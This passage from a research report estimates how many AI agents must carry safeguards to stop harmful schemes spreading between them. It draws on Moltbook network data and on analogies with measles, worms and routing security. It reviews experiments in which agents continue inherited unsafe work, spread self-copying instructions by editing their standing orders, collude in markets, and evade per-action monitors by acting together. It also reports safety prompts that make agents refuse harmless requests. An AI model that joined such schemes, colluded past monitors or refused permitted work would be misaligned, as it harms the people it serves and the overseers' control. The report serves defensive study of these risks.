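Several research groups have mapped Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026 and is divided into topic boards. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that one board, "general", held 70% of all posts, while more than 2,000 small boards shared about a fifth.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, measured how much the large boards connect agents. They counted two agents as linked if both had posted on the same board during the site's first twelve days. The 10,191 agents had about 32 million links, or roughly 60% of all possible pairs. When the researchers left out boards with more than 100 members, only 804 agents still had links, and these fell into 99 communities with few links between them.

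On Moltbook, then, rules on a few large boards would cover most of the places where agents meet. However, agents that post on the same board may not read each other's posts, and they might move to smaller boards if the large ones became strict. Moltbook has one owner, which could set rules for all boards at once. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report from March 2026 that Meta had acquired the site.

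Direct exchanges between agents are concentrated too. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* counted comments and replies as connections and found that 22,021 agents had an average of 19 connections but a median of 5. One agent had 16,879. This agent alone raises κ to about 680 in the branching-factor formula, which puts the threshold for random adoption above 99.8%.

Much would depend on whether the hub agent adopted. If 95% of the agents adopted at random, about 1,100 would remain unsafeguarded. The hub would have a one-in-twenty chance of being among them, and in that case it would directly connect up to 840 of the others.

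The formula assumes that connections are random apart from each agent's degree. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) checked this by rewiring the network at random while keeping every agent's degree. The giant component stayed about the same size, so degrees largely explain how connected the site is overall. The real network, however, had more tightly knit communities than the rewired versions.

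Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, ran removal tests on a larger set of comments from almost 40,000 agents. They removed agents in three ways: at random, by how many others had commented on their posts, and by how many others they had commented on. The table shows the size of the largest connected group after the removals, as a share of its original size.

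| Agents removed | At random | Most commented on | Most active commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing agents at random had almost no effect beyond the loss of those agents. Removing the 400 or so most active commenters shrank the largest group by a quarter, while removing the same number of popular agents barely affected it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* supports this finding, since agents that commented widely were much more likely than popular agents to lie on the shortest routes between other agents. A platform can easily identify the accounts that write to the most others from its own records.

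Even so, removing a fifth of all agents in the most effective order left about 6,000 in one group. A method like Braunstein and colleagues' would probably do better than a simple ranking, but on these figures, adoption by a modest number of hubs would not have fragmented Moltbook.

Comments also give a rough picture of who can recruit whom. Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, so their map of comments lacks many links to the busiest accounts. They also point out that the site did little to verify whether agents or humans ran its accounts. For half of the accounts, less than three minutes passed between the first and last recorded action. The number of agents available to join a collective at any one time may therefore have been much smaller than the total number of accounts.

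Different parts of the same system are concentrated to different degrees. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, studied 90,704 Moltbook agents. They placed 93.5% in a barely active periphery and identified 66 hubs and 11 "super-connectors" at the other end. The agents shared the OpenClaw framework, which is open-source and lets a language model take actions and use outside services, but they ran on their users' own hardware and used models from various providers.

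A safeguard built into OpenClaw could thus reach most of these agents, although users can alter the software because it is open source. No single hosting company could reach most of them, and each model provider could reach only the agents that use its models. A firm that runs its own agents could cover them with one decision. In OpenAI's case, that decision could cover the tens of thousands of agents it ran in the experiments METR described, as well as any message boards it provides for them.

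### When non-adopters cluster

One firm's unsafeguarded agents can form a large group despite 90% adoption overall, as the previous section noted. Where further adopters would help most is clearer with two groups. Suppose 10,000 agents have five contacts on average and are divided as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Adoption share | 98% | 30% | 84.4% |
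| Unsafeguarded agents | 160 | 1,400 | 1,560 |

If contacts were random across both groups, each unsafeguarded agent that received a message would pass it on to 5 × 0.156, or 0.78, other unsafeguarded agents on average. Messages would so die out, and the average fragment would have between four and five members.

Now suppose that 90% of group B's contacts are with other members of group B, perhaps because they all work for one firm. Each unsafeguarded agent in group B then leads to 5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 3.15, others in the group, and about 1,330 of group B's 1,400 unsafeguarded agents form one connected group.

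Persuading the last 160 agents in group A to adopt would raise overall adoption to 86% but have almost no effect on group B. Breaking up group B would require raising its adoption from 30% to about 78%, which takes roughly 950 more adopters. Reporting adoption for each cluster of agents that work together is therefore more informative than reporting a single average.

Overall adoption still limits the damage, since a group of unsafeguarded agents can't be larger than the total number of agents without safeguards. At 84.4% adoption, that total is 1,560 in this example. Clustering determines how many of those agents end up in a single connected group.

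None of the Moltbook studies records which agents carry safeguards, so they can't show whether non-adopters cluster there. They do show that the opportunity to cluster varies with the kind of contact. In Price and colleagues' data, about 70% of the comment links ran between communities, which would tend to mix adopters with non-adopters. But 14 of the 100 agents with the strongest ties through shared boards all promoted the same cryptocurrency, posted on the same few boards and were almost all linked to one another. If a single owner ran those 14 agents and declined the safeguard, the 14 would stay connected even if every other agent adopted it.

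## What has partial adoption achieved in other networks?

Health agencies and network engineers have long worked with safeguards that only part of a population adopts. Their experience tests the threshold formulas in practice. It also shows why some people adopt a safeguard and others don't, which the formulas leave out.

### Measles vaccination

The vaccination target for measles follows from the threshold formula for imperfect safeguards. Epidemiologists have traditionally put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18. At 12, 91.7% of people must be immune (1 − 1/12), and at 18, 94.4% must be. Two doses of the vaccine are 97% effective, so between 94.5% and 97.4% of people need both doses. Health agencies usually ask for 95%, which is enough only if R0 is below about 13.

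R0 is uncertain even for measles, a well-studied virus. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* used blood surveys from 172 studies in 57 countries and produced estimates from 0.93 to 147. Fewer than 13% of the studies gave a value between 12 and 18. If R0 for one virus can vary this much between places, a single adoption target for all networks of AI agents is unlikely to be right.

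Average coverage can also hide local gaps, so the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) asks for 95% "across all communities, without exception". *Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* (Crisp, Milton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.2% of kindergarten children in Texas had the vaccine, but that coverage in the counties affected by a 2025 outbreak ranged from 77.3% to 94.6%. If R0 is 15, each case leads to about 1.4 others at the state average and to almost 4 at 77.3%. The outbreak began in a close-knit community and reached 762 confirmed cases, with two deaths. Of the first 207 patients, 97% had no record of vaccination. Health workers held 33 vaccination clinics in the first month but gave only about 275 doses, because many in the community distrusted outside institutions.

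An outbreak in South Carolina that began in October 2025 was larger, with 997 cases, but most were in one part of one county. In that county 88.9% of students had the immunisations schools require, and at one school in the wider region only 17% did, according to ABC News' *Here's how South Carolina officials beat back a measles outbreak*. Officials there had more success than those in Texas. Vaccinations in the county rose by 94% on the year before, and schools quarantined 874 students, according to WTOP News' *South Carolina's measles outbreak is over after sickening nearly 1,000 people* (2026). The state's chief medical officer thought the outbreak may also have slowed because so many people had already caught the disease. It's hard to say how much of the containment came from high coverage elsewhere in the state and how much from the response.

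High vaccination coverage does not guarantee that a small group will avoid an outbreak. *Investigation of a measles outbreak in a highly vaccinated middle school* describes at least 40 cases in 2023 at a French school where 93.5% of the children had been vaccinated. The first case was detected late, and the virus had passed through two rounds of infection before anyone took control measures. Few people outside the school caught measles.

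Across the United States, kindergarten measles vaccination coverage fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year, just above the target, to 92.4% in 2025–26, just below it. By 12 November 2026 the country had recorded 5,412 measles cases that year, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Five days later PAHO withdrew the country's measles elimination status, which requires that no single strain circulate for 12 months, as Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports. The case count was nonetheless tiny for a country of more than 300 million people. Coverage somewhat below the target still prevented most of the harm, but it could no longer stop the disease from persisting.

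The comparison between measles and AI agents fails in two ways. People who recover from measles are immune, so an outbreak leaves fewer people to infect, whereas an agent that restarts with a fresh context could join a collective again. Operators can also start thousands of new unsafeguarded agents in a day, while a population of children changes slowly.

### Filtering internet worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another through a flaw in their software, without any human action. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Each infected machine tried about ten random internet addresses a second. Roughly one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine infected a new one about every 20 minutes.

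Any infected machine could contact any other, much as agents can on a shared message board. Because there was no sparse network of contacts to break up, defenders could only block the routes between machines. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how many routes defenders would have to block and how quickly, using a map of 11,582 networks and the locations of the machines that Code-Red had actually infected.

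When every machine had a filter, containment depended on reaction time. Filters that recognised the worm's code kept infections below 1% after a day if they started within two hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if defenders reacted within 20 minutes, because by then each infected machine had typically infected another.

The researchers then kept the two-hour reaction time but gave filters to only some networks. They compared randomly chosen customer networks, which filtered the traffic entering and leaving them, with the largest internet providers, which could also filter traffic passing through them.

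| Who filtered | Routes between vulnerable machines covered | Machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 75% | More than 25% |
| 20 largest providers | 95% | A minority |
| 40 largest providers | 98% | Less than 5% |

These figures are cautious because 95% of the simulated outbreaks were no worse. Coverage had to be so high because an infected machine that found a new victim every 20 minutes would find about 72 in a day. Filters had to cover almost 99% of routes to reduce that to one.

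Filters at the 100 largest providers could not contain a faster worm that tried 100 addresses a second from each infected machine. Even when the filters reacted in under a second, infections reached at least 18%. The filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, and the worm spread over the rest.

The placement of filters made a large difference throughout. Filters at 100 providers contained worms better than filters at more than 5,000 customer networks, half of the total. This simulated result supports the theory that safeguarding hubs is more efficient. In the real outbreak, engineers set up filters by hand at individual networks, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. Repairing the flaw was even slower, taking sixteen days for most machines.

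Code-Red sent the same code every time, so a single description could block every copy. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that kept changing its code could require a separate description for each infected machine. Agents can reword an invitation each time they send it, so they are closer to this harder case. Internet providers also can't read encrypted messages between agents, so the filters would have to be on message boards, at gateways or with the firms that run the models. On the other hand, an agent may decline an invitation, whereas a vulnerable machine in the simulation always became infected on contact.

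### Checking who owns an internet address

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on. The protocol they use, BGP, originally had no way to check these announcements. A network can therefore carry out a hijack, announcing someone else's addresses and receiving traffic meant for the owner.

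In the main defence, address owners publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses, and other networks discard announcements that conflict with those records, a step called origin validation. This protects an address only if its owner has signed a record and other networks check announcements against it.

Networks were slow to adopt RPKI, a system in which owners sign records for their address blocks and networks check them. *Are We There Yet?* (Gilad, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) called adoption "frustratingly sluggish" and considered most of the internet insecure. Several very large networks then began checking records, including Cloudflare in 2018 and Google and Amazon in 2021, according to *RPKI* (2024). By July 2026, owners had signed 67% of address blocks, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. It also cites measurements in which only 12.3% of networks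 had full protection from validation and 36.2% did no checking.

Those last two figures understate the actual protection. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found that an announcement that conflicts with the records reaches only a third to a half as much of the internet as it otherwise would. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes most of this effect to the tier-1 providers, the dozen or so networks that don't pay any other network to carry their traffic. A tier-1 provider that rejects a false announcement also doesn't pass it on to networks that do no checking themselves.

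One provider's change can have a visible effect within hours. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) tracked 438 blocks of addresses with conflicting announcements. About 200 of these announcements were visible through Angola Cables, a global provider, until it apparently tightened its checks. The number fell to about 60 the same day and later to between 4 and 20. Across all the networks in the study, however, the share of test traffic heading to the wrong network fell only from 17.9% to 14.0%.

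Non-adopters can still undo some of an adopter's protection. If a hijacker announces a smaller block inside the owner's block, routers that accept the announcement use it, because they always choose the most specific route. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) cites a finding that such hijacks still succeed 40% of the time when 60% of networks check records. The paper also describes hijacks that partial adoption makes harder to notice. A network that checks can reject the false announcement and send its traffic along the correct route, but a neighbour that accepted the announcement can then divert the traffic. The first network's records show nothing wrong. Similarly, a safeguarded agent might refuse to join a collective but hand part of its ordinary work to an agent that has joined.

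Checking also has a drawback for the networks that do it. Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* counts more than 6,000 conflicting announcements on any given day, with no meaningful decline over time. According to *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025), harmless mistakes in the records cause about 79% of the conflicting announcements on a typical day. Networks that discard these announcements may cut off legitimate traffic. A safeguard that makes agents refuse many legitimate requests would give their owners a similar reason to switch it off.

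The internet is a more favourable case for partial adoption than AI agents are, because traffic between distant networks usually has to cross a few large providers that can't be replaced quickly. Agents that are blocked on one channel may be able to open another within seconds.

### Checking the whole route

Origin validation doesn't check the path an announcement claims to have taken, so an attacker can name the rightful owner as the destination and falsely claim a short route to it. Engineers designed path validation to stop this. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) studied what path validation would achieve if only some networks adopted it.

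A path counts as secure only if every network along it has adopted. If half of all networks adopt at random, a path through four networks has a one-in-sixteen chance of being secure. This is an extreme version of a safeguard that works only if both ends of a connection have it.

Adopters also have to keep accepting insecure routes, or they would lose contact with everyone who hasn't adopted. This allows a *downgrade attack*, in which the attacker offers an adopter a false insecure route that is shorter or cheaper than the secure one. Whether the attack works depends on how the adopter ranks security against cost and length. In a survey of 100 network operators, only 10% said they would put security first. Another 20% would put it after cost but before length, and 41% after both. The rest gave no answer.

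Lychev and colleagues simulated routing attacks on a map of 39,056 networks, some of which had adopted path validation. Large partial deployments gave excellent protection when adopters ranked security above cost and length in choosing routes. Under the ranking that operators preferred, which put security last, path validation added very little to origin validation. Ranking security after cost but before length did not help much either, even when half of all networks had adopted path validation. Some networks fell victim to attacks they would have escaped if nobody had adopted it.

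Downgrade attacks made adoption by tier-1 providers almost useless, so the researchers recommended starting with the next tier of large providers. This qualifies the advice to safeguard hubs first, because a hub's safeguard helps only if the hub acts on it even when an insecure option is cheaper or more convenient. An AI agent that can check credentials but accepts unverified partners whenever they respond faster would have the same weakness.

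The study predates any wide use of path validation, which is still rare, and its results depend on what operators said they would do. Ipregistry reports that 2.5% of networks had published records for a newer form of path validation by July 2026. If AI agents refuse by default from the start, they need not copy the ranking that made the older design so weak.

### Filtering false sender addresses

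Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender's address, and a computer can put in a false one. Attackers use this to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to many servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim.

A provider can use a simple filter to drop any packet that leaves its network with a sender's address from outside it. But this mainly stops the provider's own customers from attacking others, and the provider remains exposed to floods that start in networks without the filter. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), in *SAVing the Internet*, identify this as the obstacle to adoption, since the provider pays for the filter and the rest of the internet benefits.

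Efforts to get network operators to filter out false source addresses have had little success. *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) uses a project that has measured filtering since 2005 through volunteers who run a test program on their own computers. The researchers tried several ways of getting operators to fix networks that let false addresses through. They succeeded for 352 blocks of 256 addresses each, but about ten times as many blocks remained unfixed, 21% of them for more than six months.

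Outsiders also have trouble finding out which networks filter. A thesis also titled *SAVing the Internet* explains that testing a network requires access from inside it or from the provider that connects it to the internet. Large providers further along the route can't easily filter for everyone else, because they carry traffic from so many networks that they often can't tell which sender addresses are legitimate.

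AI agents differ in that an owner gains something when an agent refuses to join a collective, because the agent keeps working on the owner's task. The resemblance is closer for relaying, because when an agent declines to pass on an invitation, almost all of the benefit goes to other people, and outsiders can't easily check whether it would have passed the invitation on.

### Why some safeguards did better

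The cases differ in whom the safeguard protects, whether a few operators can act for everyone, and how the threat can respond.

| Safeguard | Does it protect the adopter? | Can a few large operators protect the rest? | How the threat can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | Yes | No | Hardly at all |
| Worm filters | Yes | Yes, if the worm is slow | Spread faster or vary its code |
| Origin validation | Partly | To a large extent | Announce smaller blocks |
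| Path validation | Mostly on fully secure paths | Hardly | Offer a cheaper or shorter false route |
| Sender-address filters | Hardly | Not easily | Attack from unfiltered networks |

Measles vaccines are probably adopted more widely than sender-address filters largely because they protect the people who adopt them. Many American schools also require the vaccine, while no comparable rule applies to most internet providers. Even with this self-interest, vaccination rates in some small groups were far below the average, and the outbreaks happened in those groups.

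Where adopting a safeguard does little for the adopter, a few large operators can make up for low adoption elsewhere, but only if most traffic passes through them and they discard what the safeguard flags. Tier-1 providers meet both conditions for origin validation. For path validation, they carry the traffic but would often accept the false route. The operator of a busy message board for agents is in the same position as a tier-1 provider that validates origins, as long as the agents have no other board to use.

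AI agents seem more able to adapt to safeguards than the threats in any of these cases. The measles virus does not look for unvaccinated communities, and worms and hijacks change only when a human attacker changes them. Agents that want to recruit others could test different messages, notice which agents refuse and look for those that don't. If they did, an adoption target based on how well a safeguard works today would be too low.

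The time available to respond also matters. South Carolina had six months to persuade people to accept a vaccine that many had earlier declined, while engineers had a few hours to respond to Code-Red. Agents can exchange messages in seconds, so developers and platforms would need safeguards running before a collective starts to form, or systems that respond without waiting for a human.

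## How readily do AI agents join in, and how well do safeguards stop them?

The threshold formula requires estimates of how often agents join when another agent tries to recruit them, and of how many of those cases a safeguard prevents. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide possible values for both, but the values differ considerably and all come from simulations or constructed tasks.

### Starting a scheme and following one

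In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, describe the spread of bad behaviour among agents as an epidemic. It starts when one agent departs from its task without prompting from others, which they call an accidental mutation. Contagion follows if other agents receive its plan and carry it out. An agent recovers, ending its part in the scheme, when it corrects itself or an operator resets it.

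Even very rare mutations can happen somewhere in a large fleet. If an agent goes wrong once in 100,000 decisions, a fleet of 10,000 agents has a 63% chance of at least one mutation after ten decisions each. How far the mutation then spreads depends on R0, which in the simplest version of the model is the number of agents that receive an affected agent's plan before it recovers, times the chance that each adopts it. Training agents to go wrong less often would make outbreaks rarer but wouldn't lower R0.

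To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios based on administrative and technical jobs, such as releasing software or handling refunds. In each scenario, the agent had one tool whose use would break the rules and another that would finish the job safely. The agent faced each scenario in three ways: as a normal task, as a direct request to do the harmful thing, and as unfinished work from another agent that had already accepted the harmful request and was about to act on it. In the third case, the only new instruction was to continue. A log outside the agent's control recorded the number of prohibited actions that the agent itself completed.

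| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Inheriting the work explains only part of the jump from 0–5% to 40–95%, because the inherited record contained a harmful request that some models would have obeyed anyway. Qwen obeyed it 90% of the time. For the other three models, inheriting the work added 30 to 45 percentage points. An agent that refuses a harmful request from a user may therefore still do the same job when it inherits it half finished.

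The researchers also gave two of the models only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the inherited record. DeepSeek did no harm in these runs, but it stalled or ran out of time instead of completing the job safely. GLM-5.3-flash did harm in six of its 60 runs with a shortened record, and all six of those records still contained a complete action ready to execute. A finished action seems to influence the next agent more than a long stretch of unfinished reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents get fresh authorisation before they carry out anything they inherit, but they haven't tested how much this would help.

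These adoption figures are uncertain. A Qwen model altered to refuse less wrote all the histories, and real agents that go wrong may leave different records. Each model was tested on each scenario only once per condition. Even a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could have a true harm rate as high as 13.9%, so the test can't measure how often mutations arise. The formula also requires the chance that an agent both joins and starts recruiting. The test stopped after one handoff, so it didn't show whether the agents that continued the unsafe work would have passed it on.

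### Spread over several steps

In an experiment with longer chains, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas and instructions that lead an agent to pass them on can spread, but that the spread is easy to interrupt. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and lost their working memory between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. The researchers ran many trials and kept the versions that spread best.

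When the instruction was to perform some action, the original carrier converted 61% of the agents it met. Most later carriers saved the instruction in the file that holds their standing orders, and these converted 55%. About one in eight saved it elsewhere and converted only 17%. Later carriers averaged about 50%, so the instruction keeps spreading if each carrier meets more than two agents.

The gap between 55% and 17% suggests a possible safeguard, which is to prevent agents from editing their own standing orders. With five contacts per carrier, R0 is about 2.5 on average but only 0.85 for carriers that saved the instruction elsewhere, so this safeguard might be enough to stop the spread. The effect could be smaller than these figures suggest, because the agents that chose another file may have been less convinced to begin with.

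Even without safeguards, several things weakened the spread. Agents with other work to do often forgot to pass the instruction on. Broad ideologies drifted as agents reworded them, and in one chain a message about American dominance turned into remarks about the computer system the agents ran on. Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content. Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

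The most effective safeguard was one paragraph in an agent's standing orders warning about self-spreading ideas. It made the agent almost totally immune, even to new versions of the ideas that the researchers bred specifically to get past it. The warned agent often persuaded the agent carrying the self-spreading instruction to delete it. If the immunity holds outside the experiment, a safeguard with an efficacy near 1 needs only a few lines of text.

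Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a copy of Moltbook, where the same methods produced nothing that spread well. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the content. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. They call the risk real but currently limited.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives more reason for concern because, in its larger simulations, harmful instructions reached 60–80% of assistants that had no direct contact with one another, in chains of up to eight steps. In both studies, people designed the content to spread, so a scheme an agent improvises would probably spread less, unless agents learned to refine their own messages in the same way.

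### One invitation or several

Using a single adoption probability means assuming that each contact has the same effect regardless of what the other contacts do. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested this assumption with two small language models. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the agent was to accept it too.

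The probability that an agent accepted a claim followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply once enough peers agreed. The steep rise took fewer peers when the claim was plausible and the sources were trusted. For one plausible forecast, agents needed the support of three peers if those peers were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted a claim from a single peer, while agents instructed to be sceptical never accepted it.

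If joining a collective works like this, safeguards have a benefit that the formula leaves out, which is that they reduce the number of contacts who can invite an agent. At 70% adoption, an agent with ten contacts has on average only three that could invite it. Three invitations could be enough if the agent trusts those contacts, but not if it needs nine. Agents with sceptical instructions also effectively add to the adoption share, even if their operators didn't intend those instructions as a safeguard.

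The effect of network shape also differs between studies. In simulations with 30 agents, a claim reached 67% of agents when neighbours shared many neighbours and 43% when links were random. Vaid's experiment with cheating on a programming task, described earlier, tended towards the opposite pattern. Agents may copy a shortcut after one example but need several before accepting a doubtful claim, and tightly knit groups provide that repetition. It is unclear whether joining a collective is more like copying a shortcut or accepting a claim, and accepting a weather forecast is very different from joining an unauthorised scheme.

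### How long agents stay involved

The recovery rate can affect R0 as much as the chance of joining does. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, projects an R0 between 21 and 32 if each agent has five active contacts and operators clean up 5% of affected agents per round of interaction. At that R0, at least 95% of agents would need the safeguard, even if it worked perfectly. If operators cleaned up half of the affected agents each round, the same formula would give an R0 of roughly 2, and about half of agents would need the safeguard. The 5% is an assumption, so the high R0 depends as much on the assumed clean-up rate as on the agents' behavior.

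Shutting down the agents that started a scheme may not stop it once others have joined, because those others may not recover without help. In simulations, Banerjee and Moghaddas planted agents that permanently believed a claim, waited until every agent had accepted it, and then removed the planted agents. The others still believed it.

### Written bans and enforced rules

The market experiment in *Institutional AI* compares telling agents not to collude with penalising them when they do. Two agents ran rival firms selling the same two products, and in each round they chose how much of each product to make. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could both profit by dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product.

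Some pairs played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. For the remaining pairs, software monitored the public market data and applied a published schedule of penalties, which the paper calls a governance graph. The penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and ended in suspension. Firms that returned to competing could regain good standing. Each condition had 90 runs.

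| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

Enforcement cut severe collusion by 89%. It reduced collusion on the broader measure by 66%, which still left collusion in about a quarter of runs. The written ban made no reliable difference, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

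The threat of penalties did not stop most firms from colluding early on. The software issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. The first penalty usually took effect around round five. Enforcement therefore corrected collusion more than it prevented it. That suits a market where a few bad rounds do little harm, but it would be less useful against a collective that needs only a few minutes to do harm.

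The 89% figure has two other limitations. The software triggered penalties using the same kinds of market measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents that colluded in ways those measures missed would have appeared not to collude. The rules also covered both firms in every market, so the figure is an estimate for a platform that polices everyone, whereas the formula's *e* describes a safeguard that only some agents carry.

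Fines also work only on agents that try to avoid losing money, and only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from colluding. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds that operators can copy a penalised agent, alter it slightly and redeploy it under a new identity at almost no cost. A market with two fixed firms doesn't allow for this.

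### Safeguards that miss collusion

A safeguard that works against one bad agent can fail against two that cooperate. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared four safeguards on a task in which several agents repaired different faults in the same software. In some runs an attacker controlled one agent, and in others two agents colluded. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

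| Safeguard | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Safety prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that checks each action | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers past actions | 12% | 34% |
| Separate model that filters what agents read | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian worked well against a single compromised agent, but none of the four safeguards made a measurable difference against collusion. The apparent harm from the safety prompt could easily be due to chance, since the true success rate without any safeguard could be anywhere from 19% to 44%. For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

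According to Hagag and colleagues, the failure occurred because each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The software in the market experiment instead examined both firms' actions together, which may be part of why it succeeded. A safeguard that checks only one agent at a time might have an efficacy close to zero against a collective, even if it scores well on ordinary attacks.

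ORBIT tests agents that already collude, so it doesn't show how well a prompt stops an agent from joining. In another ORBIT task, which involved sharing out software jobs, colluding agents gained no advantage over the rest, so a safeguard had none to remove.

A short warning stopped nearly all spread in one experiment, while written instructions failed in two others. The most likely explanation is that the instructions asked for different things. Agents lost nothing by ignoring a stranger's self-copying message, but the firms in the market could obey the ban only by giving up profit. A prompt that blocks recruitment by strangers might therefore do little about a scheme that helps agents with their own tasks. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents in repeated three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour as they interacted, and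 that repeating their instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing traits the model already had reduced the drift.

### The cost in useful cooperation

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated seven agents running a chemistry laboratory to measure how much safeguards make agents less cooperative. They gave one agent a malicious instruction that would have caused an explosion if the group had carried it out. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests.

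The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. One added safety instructions to the prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each kind had a passive version, which only told or showed agents how to refuse, and an active version, which also had them work against the spread.

| Safeguard in every agent | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
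|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented roughly half of the explosions, but agents then turned down many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted only 17% of them, down from 92%. The active vaccine prevented 57% of explosions without measurably reducing cooperation. Even if every agent had it, that efficacy would be too low to stop spread when R0 is above about 2.3.

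All the models in that study are old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of good teamwork. ORBIT tested newer models and found that safeguards interfered less with useful work in most cases. Its monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and finished about as many tasks as before. Filtering what agents read lowered the share of faults they repaired by about nine percentage points.

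### Measured values in the formula

Suppose an agent that joins a scheme contacts five others before it recovers. In Wu and colleagues' main test, the figures for inherited work ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. If each contacted agent adopts the scheme with probability 0.4, R0 is 2, and half of all agents need a perfect safeguard to stop the scheme from spreading. At 0.95, R0 is 4.75 and the share rises to 79%. If the safeguard prevents only 89% of joinings, about 89% of agents need it.

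The table adds the average of about 0.5 from *Mind Viruses* and the weaker 66% effect from the market experiment.

| Chance that a contact adopts | R0 with five contacts | Target, perfect safeguard | Target, efficacy 0.89 | Target, efficacy 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 50% | 56% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 60% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 79% | 89% | Out of reach |

These inputs come from different experiments. The values 0.40 and 0.95 describe agents that inherited unfinished office work, while 0.89 and 0.66 describe fines in a market with two firms. Nothing suggests that a rule that breaks up a price cartel would prevent the same share of agents from continuing another agent's unsafe work. The table shows how much the target changes with the inputs, but it doesn't establish the target's actual value.

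The 60% figure is the only one for which both numbers come from the same experiment, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues measured adoption and the effect of a nearly perfect safeguard. It could be too high for agents with ordinary work to do, because the researchers had bred the instructions to spread and warned agents sometimes cured agents they met that carried the instructions. It could also be too low for a scheme that agents have their own reasons to join.

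Choosing a row is harder when agents run different models. If half of the agents run a model that joins in with probability 0.4, half run one that joins in with probability 0.95, and they mix freely, R0 is about 3.4 and 70% of agents need a perfect safeguard. If the more susceptible agents deal only with one another, 79% of them need the safeguard, whatever the other agents do.

The formula also doesn't cover some kinds of harm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that uncompromised agents can amplify what a compromised agent writes in a shared space without being recruited, for example by trading on a false report. Safeguards against joining don't prevent this.

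The number of contacts is an assumption throughout, and it matters as much as the chance of joining. At an adoption probability of 0.4, the collective can't keep spreading if each agent contacts only two others. If each agent contacts twenty, R0 is 8, and a safeguard with an efficacy of 0.89 would have to cover 98% of agents to stop the spread.

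## Does a collective need a critical mass?

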